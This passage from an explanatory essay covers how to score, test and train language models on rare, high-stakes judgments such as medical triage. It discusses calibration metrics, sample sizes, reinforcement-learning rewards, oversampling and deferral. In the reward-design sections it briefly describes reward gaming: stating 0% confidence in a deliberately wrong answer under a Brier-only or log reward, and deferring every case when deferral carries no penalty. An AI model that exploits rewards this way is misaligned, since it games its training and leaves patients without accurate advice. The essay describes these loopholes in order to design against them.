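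Another reply is to test estimates for the parts of a catastrophe that happen more often, such as the failure of a single safeguard. But how those estimates combine can remain uncertain. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. If they always fail together, both fail 1% of the time. Even perfectly calibrated estimates for each safeguard would therefore leave the risk anywhere from a tenth of the 0.1% threshold to ten times that threshold.

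## How to score and test judgments about rare events

The usual scores for probabilities work poorly for rare events, but fairly simple formulas can improve them. Triage tests often include only a handful of distinct emergencies, and better tests need many more cases.

### The Brier score and the log score

If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster states q, the mistake adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The same mistake adds

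p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

| True chance | Stated chance | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.041 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.00036 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.00040 | 0.0008 |

On average, the Brier score penalizes estimating a 2% risk at 0.1% slightly less than estimating a 50% chance at 52%, while the log score penalizes the first error about 50 times more than the second.

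The reason is that each score represents a different mix of decisions. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) imagine many users who rely on the same forecasts but take precautions at different probability thresholds. The Brier score is proportional to their average loss if the thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so thresholds below 1% get only 1% of the weight. The log score spreads the weight evenly over the logit scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 50% to 91%. Accuracy, the most common measure at two of the three research conferences they surveyed, reflects only decisions made at a 50% threshold.

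The log score has its own drawback, because a few surprises can decide the result. Suppose 50 unrelated events each have a 2% chance. There is a 36% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0.1% every time beats one who correctly said 2%. If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the penalty is infinite, so testers usually have to set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%, and cannot detect errors below it. The pseudonymous writer accelxr notes in *Automated Oracle* that a cautious forecaster facing a small set of questions may hedge toward 50% to avoid one disastrous score. A badly designed contest could therefore encourage compression.

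### Expected calibration error and flat confidence

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups, or bins, usually by dividing the scale into equal parts. With n forecasts in total and n_b in bin b, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in b − share of events in b that happened|

Errors can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model states 2% for 1,000 events with a true chance of 0.1%, and 5% for another 1,000 with a true chance of 6.9%. Its estimates are compressed, but in a bin from 0% to 10% the average forecast and the average true chance are both 3.5%, so the expected gap is zero. If the bin is split at 3%, each new bin has an expected gap of 1.9 percentage points. Bins with few forecasts also have little effect on the ECE. If a model is wrong by 50 points on 1% of its forecasts, the ECE rises by only half a point.

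The number of bins can change the ECE in practice too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of measuring confidence in small Qwen models. For a probe of the models' internal activity, the ECE was 5.0 points with 15 bins and 3.4 points with 10, on the same 842 questions.

A model can also get a good ECE by giving nearly the same confidence every time. *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*, a small independent project from 2026, asked six models how many species belong to various groups of birds. GPT-4o had the best ECE of the six because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. The benchmark has only 54 items per model, and its author says it has too little statistical power to separate the best models. But the problem with the ECE doesn't depend on the sample, because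 any model that gives 60% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

Splitting the Brier score into parts exposes this fault:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between the average forecast in a bin and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all bins. Resolution measures how much that share varies between bins, so it is zero for a model that always states the same confidence. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Ghosh and colleagues used this split to compare the models' recalibrated stated confidence with how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed.

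| Measure of confidence | ECE (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 3.7 points | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement between answers | 7.0 points | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than agreement between answers because it stays close to the base rate of 28%, but agreement has twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

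The ECE also doesn't show the direction of errors. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed gap, the average confidence minus the share of correct answers. On its 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best Brier scores among 15 models (0.103), but its gap was negative on all four types of question, meaning it was somewhat too cautious about its own answers. A single signed gap can't detect compression, because estimates that are too high at the low end cancel out those that are too low at the high end. Testers need to calculate the gap separately for each tail.

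### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and random noise that nobody can predict. The "perfect" forecaster states the knowable part, the "unconditional" forecaster always states the long-run average, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

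| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best when only extreme outcomes are counted. Even a perfect forecast looks too low for extreme cases in this analysis, as it would in any analysis that groups cases by what actually happened.

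The public often assigns blame in the same way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

A triage test that reports only the share of emergencies missed has the same flaw, because it rewards sending everyone to hospital. The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases once the noise was small enough. By analogy, a test of obvious strokes would probably rank chatbots sensibly, while a test of early, ambiguous symptoms would favour the most alarmist chatbots.

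Keeping every case but giving disasters more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the score is no longer proper, meaning that forecasters can improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose errors on events that happen count ten times as much as errors on events that don't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1% then gets the best expected score by reporting 9.2%.

### Scores weighted toward part of the scale

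The remedy is to choose a region of interest in advance and score every case, whatever happened. For probabilities, Flores and colleagues do this by limiting the decision thresholds to a range from a to b. Their method moves any forecast below a up to a and any forecast above b down to b, an operation called clipping, and then takes the squared error:

clipped score = (clip(p) − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The full version also subtracts a term that depends only on the outcomes and divides by b − a, but neither step changes which forecaster scores better on a given set of cases.

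Suppose half of a test's questions are ordinary and half are about rare dangers, and the users take precautions at risk thresholds between 0.1% and 1%.

| | True chance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Rare dangers | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Added to average Brier score | | 0.00018 | 0.00125 |
| Added to average clipped score | | 0.00004 | 0 |

Model A gets the better Brier score, even though it overstates every rare danger twentyfold. Clipping replaces any estimate above 1% with 1%, which removes the difference between answers of 50% and 55% on the ordinary questions, so model B then scores better. Clipping also removes the difference between 2% and 60%, so testers should report the clipped score alongside an ordinary one.

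The range of thresholds used for scoring can change which model a doctor should choose. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer. Experts recommend different risk thresholds for preventive treatment, between 1.66% and 3%. Over the whole scale, a model trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, its score was about 18% better than theirs.

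Some forecasts concern a quantity, such as the damage from a cyberattack, and give a probability for every possible amount. Lerch and colleagues describe a weighted score for these:

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the amount will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual amount y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The formula computes a Brier score at every level z and adds up the scores with weights w(z), which can be zero below the level where damage becomes serious. In their simulation, with weight only on the region containing the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster again came first (0.018), with the unconditional forecaster close behind (0.019) and the extremist last (0.575). *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar remedy for single-number forecasts.

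Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighting helps much in identifying the better of two forecasters. In several of their simulations, the ordinary log score did this at least as reliably as weighted scores, partly because it uses information from the whole range of outcomes. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighting is useful when only one region matters, since a forecaster may be good there and poor elsewhere. This seems right for a model used only to flag rare dangers.

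*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for forecasts of quantities, no proper scoring rule, weighted or not, can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong behaviour at the far extreme. The paper recommends checking calibration there directly, by testing whether outcomes exceed a high level as often as forecast and whether they exceed it by as much as forecast. A forecaster could be right that 1% of attacks cause more than $10 million of damage and still badly underestimate the damage those attacks do.

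### How many emergencies a test needs

A perfect record on a few emergencies is weak evidence of safety. If a model misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

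| Independent emergencies, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies in the psychiatric triage study, but its true miss rate on similar cases could still be up to 10%. To show a miss rate below 1%, a model would need to recognise about 300 emergencies without missing any. A single miss in 300 would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%.

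These figures assume that each emergency is a separate case, so they don't apply to variants of one vignette. ChatGPT Health gave the right answer in all 128 responses about textbook emergencies. If those responses were independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 2.3%. But they covered only four conditions, and if the tool's answer depends entirely on the condition, the limit is 53%.

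The truth is usually somewhere between these extremes, and statisticians estimate it with the formula

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of variants of each vignette and ρ is the correlation between answers to variants of the same vignette. In the original test, ChatGPT Health missed the four emergency vignettes 13, 15, 5 and 0 times out of 16. A standard estimate from these counts gives a ρ of about 0.6, so the 64 responses contain about as much information as six independent cases. Three misses in six cases are compatible with any miss rate from about 12% to 88%.

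To study the effect of a reassuring relative or a patient's race, researchers could write 300 different emergencies and give each one a single randomly chosen variant. Using 16 variants of 19 emergencies would take about the same number of responses but, with a ρ of 0.6, provide only as much information as about 30 independent cases.

### A test for both ends of the scale

A test needs fewer mild cases than severe ones because errors on mild cases are much more common. If a model over-triages half of mild cases, a sample of 100 is enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points. The test also needs moderate cases, where a model can err in either direction. The severe cases should include early and unusual presentations as well as textbook ones, with separate results for each.

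A triage test with a much higher share of emergencies than any clinic sees needs its results reweighted. Each case gets a weight equal to its urgency level's share of real patients divided by that level's share of the test. Suppose half the test cases are emergencies, and a model recognises 98% of them but also sends 20% of the other patients to hospital. In the test, 83% of the people it sends to hospital have an emergency. If only 1% of real patients have one, reweighting lowers that figure to about 5%. Reweighting can't correct the mix of obvious and subtle cases within a level. To correct that, researchers need to know how emergencies present among the people who use the system.

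The results should include the number of cases for every combination of reference label and model answer. Readers can then see the direction of the errors and group the cases by either the label or the answer, which is necessary to distinguish compression from ordinary error.

Several experts should label each case independently, and the test's designers should publish each expert's choice. If seven of ten doctors choose the emergency department and three choose a visit tomorrow, advising a visit tomorrow is a different kind of mistake from giving advice that all ten would reject. Experts could separately judge whether the advice is safe. In the audit by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, for example, the physician rated 20 of 23 answers clinically safe, even though the graders often disagreed about the answers' triage level.

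Because the answer format can greatly change the result, each case should appear in at least two formats, such as a choice of level and ordinary prose. The model should also be able to ask questions. The test's designers could write the patient's replies in advance to keep the test fair. In the diabetic ketoacidosis case, for example, the script would give a glucose reading of 320 if the model asked for one. The score would then depend on whether the model asked, what it advised after the reply, and how many messages it took to give that advice.

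OpenAI already uses simulated users to test conversations about mental health. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but that OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. Deliberately difficult simulations can therefore reveal weaknesses without showing how often they matter in ordinary use.

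### HealthBench and emergency referrals

HealthBench, OpenAI's main public test of health advice, has some of these features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic scenarios in 49 languages and about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 checks the answers against the criteria, and its judgments agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agreed with each other. That is an average, so agreement could still be lower on the few criteria that concern emergencies.

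Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's seven themes. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this theme covers both failing to send a patient to emergency care and sending one unnecessarily. *Medmarks* (2026) describes HealthBench Consensus, a subset with 3,671 examples and 34 criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviours such as emergency referral. Models answer in prose, so a criterion can give credit for sensible conditional advice. Another theme tests whether the model asks for missing information.

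The published HealthBench scores are much less informative about emergencies than the test itself could be. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 out of 100 on HealthBench (up from 49.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant), 31.4 on a harder subset (up from 20.2) and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus (up from 94.6). It did not report a separate score for emergency referrals alongside these scores. If emergency referrals made up a tenth of the Consensus score, a model that failed a fifth of those criteria and passed everything else would still score 98. The scores also depend on how OpenAI runs the test. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company corrected that model's HealthBench results in September because of a misconfiguration.

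OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing model answers with answers that other physicians had written without AI. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than the physicians who wrote answers. This is encouraging, but the conversations were meant to represent health questions in general, so few of them may have involved an emergency.

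OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in 1,000 of them had an emergency, a 1% miss rate would mean about 2,300 missed emergencies a week. Even a perfect record on 300 emergencies would not rule out a 1% miss rate. OpenAI's results would be more useful if it published the emergency-referral scores separately, with the number of distinct emergencies and the errors in each direction.

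## Training models to judge rare, serious cases

Correcting a model's forecasts afterward can't separate a dangerous case from a harmless one if the model gave both the same number. Training might, because it changes how the model processes the cases. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The outcome depends on what the score rewards and how many serious cases the training includes.

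### Rewards for honest probabilities

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training gives it no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by subtracting a Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

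p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs the point for correctness as well as the Brier score, because with the Brier score alone a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The log score has this problem even when combined with a point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A forecaster who must give a probability for a fixed event can't cheat this way, so either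 score works for that task in principle.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often justified. The table shows accuracy and ECE on similar questions and on six other tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
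|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 37 points, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered the ECE only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the new reward. On the other tests, the error was still large with the new reward.

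These results show little about rare dangers, because the main figures don't cover the extremes separately and the confidence is in the model's own best answer, which will seldom have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

### Learning from resolved forecasts

Forecasting questions let developers reward a model directly for the probability it assigns to an event. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) points out that this training needs only the eventual outcomes, which helps because good written examples of forecasting are hard to obtain.

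Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on resolved Polymarket questions and news headlines, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw each question once, in date order. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs of their best version had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price was clearly better, at 0.151. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 8.9 points to 6.2.

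Their first attempt made the forecasts far too extreme. Of these forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. One gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron.

The cause was probably one step in the training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's answers are all close to 10%. Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the lower answers score slightly better, which pushes the forecast down. When it does happen, the higher answers score better by about nine times as much, which pushes the forecast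 up. Without the division, these pushes balance. Dividing by the spread makes every push the same size, so the more frequent downward pushes move the forecast toward 0%.

When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the two extreme groups. In a later version with more training questions and penalties for gibberish, the share was 13.1%. They don't report how often the events in these groups happened, so the forecasts there could be well calibrated or too cautious. In a betting simulation, nearly all of the best version's profit came from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%. When the price was near 0% or 100%, the model did no better than chance at betting against the market.

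Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes similar success with a larger model. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Mantic's model describes scenarios for when the event might happen, and a program calculates the probability from them. This could produce finer probabilities than the round numbers models usually write, but Mantic reports no calibration results for very low or very high probabilities.

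Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score limits the penalty for a single surprise. But the Brier score barely distinguishes 2% from 0.1%, which is a drawback for estimating rare events.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for developers, also uses the Brier score. Training on 1,024 Prophet Arena questions improved GLM-5.3's Brier score on later questions from 0.205 to 0.153. Always predicting the training base rate scored 0.229 on those later questions. The guide gives no calibration figures.

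### Why rare events teach so little

Suppose a training set has 10,000 cases and the event happens in ten of them. A model that gives every case a probability of 0.1% has a Brier score of about 0.001. Perfect predictions would lower the score by only that amount, so training barely rewards the model for learning which ten cases are dangerous. A small improvement on ordinary questions would improve the score more.

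Each outcome also carries little information. If an event doesn't happen, a trainer can't tell from that one outcome whether 1% or 0.01% was the better forecast. A market price of 1% is more informative, if the market is right. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) measured forecasts against market probabilities and reports that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training. But many rare disasters have no market.

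Models can be trained to be logically consistent even when outcomes are unknown. For example, a cyberattack costing over $10 billion can't be more likely than one costing over $1 billion. Yuan and colleagues penalized such contradictions when they trained their model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, and contradictions of this kind fell by 83%. But a model that overstated every risk tenfold could pass the same check. The penalties also depend on differences in percentage points, so contradictions between tiny probabilities are barely penalized.

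### Oversampling and its correction

The simplest way to give rare cases more influence is to show the model more of them. This is called oversampling, and it changes the base rate the model learns. If emergencies are one case in 1,000 in reality but half of the training set, the model's probabilities will be far too high for real patients. The correction is

corrected odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [r / (1 − r)]

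where π is the real base rate and r is the share of emergencies in training. With π = 0.001 and r = 0.5, the correction divides the odds by 999. An output of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

| Model's output | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

On the logit scale, the correction is a shift that subtracts 6.9 from every estimate.

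In the last two rows, the model's outputs differ by less than one percentage point, even though a 9% risk and a 50% risk call for very different responses. A model that writes its confidence in round numbers would probably give the same value for both. Milder oversampling helps a little. If emergencies made up 10% of the training set, the two outputs would be about 92% and 99%.

The formula also assumes that oversampling changed only the proportion of emergencies. If the extra emergencies are mostly textbook strokes, the model may still miss the unusual ones, and no adjustment to the base rate will fix that. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that conventional classifiers rated 27% to 31% of cases at least two levels too low, whether or not the researchers balanced the classes in training. The four leading language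 models, given only a few examples in their prompts, made no such errors on the same small test.

### Heavier penalties for missed emergencies

Another option is to penalise missed emergencies more than false alarms. With a tenfold penalty, as in the earlier example, a model that believes a risk is 1% does best to report 9.2%. More generally, if errors on events that happen count w times as much as other errors, the best answer for a model that believes the risk is p has odds of

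w × p / (1 − p)

The penalty multiplies the odds by w, just as oversampling emergencies by a factor of w would. Dividing the odds by w recovers the true probability, but only if the user knows w.

A user who doesn't know that a model was trained with a heavier penalty for missed cases may count the harm of a missed case twice. Suppose a hospital considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. It should refer patients when their risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the developer has already trained the model with a tenfold penalty for missed emergencies, the model's estimate will reach that threshold for patients whose true risk is about 1%. The hospital will then refer patients as though a missed emergency were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

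Some training objectives weight serious errors against lesser ones in a ratio that isn't obvious even to their designers. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) selects triage programs by a score that gives 85% weight to overall accuracy and 15% to the share of emergencies recognised. If emergencies are a tenth of the cases, recognising one more adds as much to the score as about 2.8 other correct answers. If they are one case in 100, it adds as much as about 19. The relative penalty for missing an emergency therefore changes with the mix of test cases, even though the harm to the patient stays the same.

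A badly chosen penalty can also push an uncertain estimate to 0% or 100%. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a triage model partly on its expected penalty, which is the penalty for each possible error weighted by the probability the model gives it. Suppose there are two levels, emergency and non-emergency, and a missed emergency is penalized three times as heavily as a false alarm. If this penalty were used alone, the model would score best by answering 0% for any risk below 25% and 100% for any risk above it. Qiang and colleagues combine it with other terms, including one that trains the probabilities separately.

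It is cleaner to train the model to give accurate probabilities and account for the harm from each kind of error when setting the decision threshold. A remote clinic and a hospital with a full emergency department can then use the same model with different thresholds, and either can change its threshold without retraining the model.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this separation on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. The cost ratio implied by the two answers varied widely between models and reasoning settings. Stating a ratio in the prompt usually moved the recommendations in the right direction. GPT-5.4's recommendations followed the stated ratios closely, the Claude models' recommendations changed less than instructed, and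 GPT-5-mini's hardly changed without reasoning.

When GPT-5-mini used reasoning, telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it recognised by roughly 50%, without adding unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an unstated preference against referral. But they found that the tool recognised fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the under-triage. Their main analysis also uses the original four emergency vignettes, which describe only two patients.

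Most of the models ranked the cases well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital choose its threshold using a sample of its own reviewed cases. This can work as long as the relationship between estimates and outcomes stays stable.

### Synthetic cases and expert rules

Real emergencies are scarce and medical records are private, so developers often generate training cases with a language model. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compares classifiers trained on patient complaints written by GPT-4. The most accurate classifier was right 96.4% of the time but missed 41% of urgent cases. A much simpler method was right only 81.0% of the time but missed 13% of urgent cases, and nearly all its errors were false alarms. Choosing a model by accuracy alone would therefore have selected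 one that missed about three times as many urgent cases.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-as-Oracle*, generated 3,000 telephone conversations about eye problems from a table of 70 rules based on professional guidance. Emergencies made up 21% of the conversations and 31% of the training examples after oversampling. Training a small model on these examples raised the number of emergencies it recognised from 4 to 29 out of 42, and its overall accuracy from 61.7% to 74.1%. Always answering "routine" would have scored 56%.

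More emergency examples were not always better. In another version, 236 extra cases based on the guidance raised the share of emergencies recognised to 83% early in training, but overall accuracy fell to 64% and over-triage reached 27%. Wang and colleagues also wrote 160 conversations in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, which could help teach the boundary between two levels. Removing or replacing them changed at most 2 of the 201 test results. The test cases had guided the design of the rules and the choice of model, so all these figures may be too favourable.

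Experts can also write down the rules they use, which doesn't require retraining the model. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a messaging service run by the non-profit Noora Health. The service's first system gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of danger signs and asked whether a message described an emergency. Clinicians then wrote 231 rules. Under one rule, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency from the second trimester but not in the first. The team tried putting the rules in the prompt. They also tried having the model extract the symptoms and a fixed program apply the rules. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported rates for 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies.

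| System | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| List of danger signs | 64 | 44 |
| Expert rules in the prompt | 24 | 87 |
| Expert rules applied by a program | 28 | 73 |

The last system caught 36 more emergencies than the first and raised 29 more false alarms, which is a very good tradeoff. In use, nurses marked 17.8% of its alarms as false, compared with 38% in the test. Jagga and colleagues warn that nurses working under time pressure can make mistakes when they correct the system, so the 17.8% may be too low. The researchers decided against training a model on their cases because the medical team couldn't read or edit a policy stored in its weights.

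### Whose labels a model learns from

Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that triage software can mistake a patient's social identity, or skill at describing symptoms, for medical need. Such software may spot a typical heart attack but fail a woman who says only that she feels "just off". Basu's main evidence is Sax and colleagues' audit of 5.3 million emergency visits, and the column reports the audit's headline error rates correctly. The column adds that triage underestimated the urgency of Black patients about 19% more often than that of White patients. Since under-triage affected about 3% of visits, the difference is well under one percentage point, though it still amounts to many patients.

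The audit shows a danger in training language models on nurses' triage decisions, although it measured triage by nurses and doesn't show that the models make the same errors. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), which trained models on the levels nurses gave to children, acknowledges that the models may reproduce existing habits. Oversampling could make this worse. Nurses missed about a third of the critically ill patients in the audit, so a developer who oversampled the patients nurses had labelled as emergencies would leave out many of the cases most important for training.

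Labels based on what later happened to the patient would include them. The researchers who built the children's models plan a test with such labels. But these labels could also include patients who showed no sign of critical illness on arrival.

### Training a model to ask or defer

Sometimes the best response to a borderline case is to ask a question. Suppose a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for sending a patient to emergency care is about 9%, and a patient's risk is 8%. A blood sugar reading would raise the risk to 40% in 18% of such patients and lower it to 1% in the rest. Without the reading, every patient stays at home, and the average harm per patient is equivalent to 0.8 false alarms. With it, the average falls to 0.19. A question that could only move the risk to 7% or 8.5% would not reduce the harm, because the patient would stay at home either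 way.

Wang and colleagues' model learned to ask questions by training on conversations in which the nurse typically spoke 11 times. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final triage level, but this made the questioning worse. Such a reward doesn't show which questions helped or when the model should have stopped asking. A better reward might include a small penalty for each question and a larger one for a wrong decision, with the largest for missed emergencies.

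The same reasoning determines when the model should pass a case to a person. If a review is 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer is always right, the model should ask for a review when the risk is between 3% and 70%. On average, it is better to send the patient home without a review when the risk is lower than that, and to refer them immediately when it is higher.

If deferring carries no penalty, a model could avoid every penalty by deferring every case. Qiang and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty when the model's average confidence falls below a target. Deferral also works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *ELICITED* (2026), which tests models that must seek information before choosing a triage level, examined errors in which a model assigned a patient from the two most urgent levels to one of the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were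 less confident in these errors than in their correct answers, but some other models were not. For those models, a rule that defers uncertain cases would miss many of the most dangerous mistakes.
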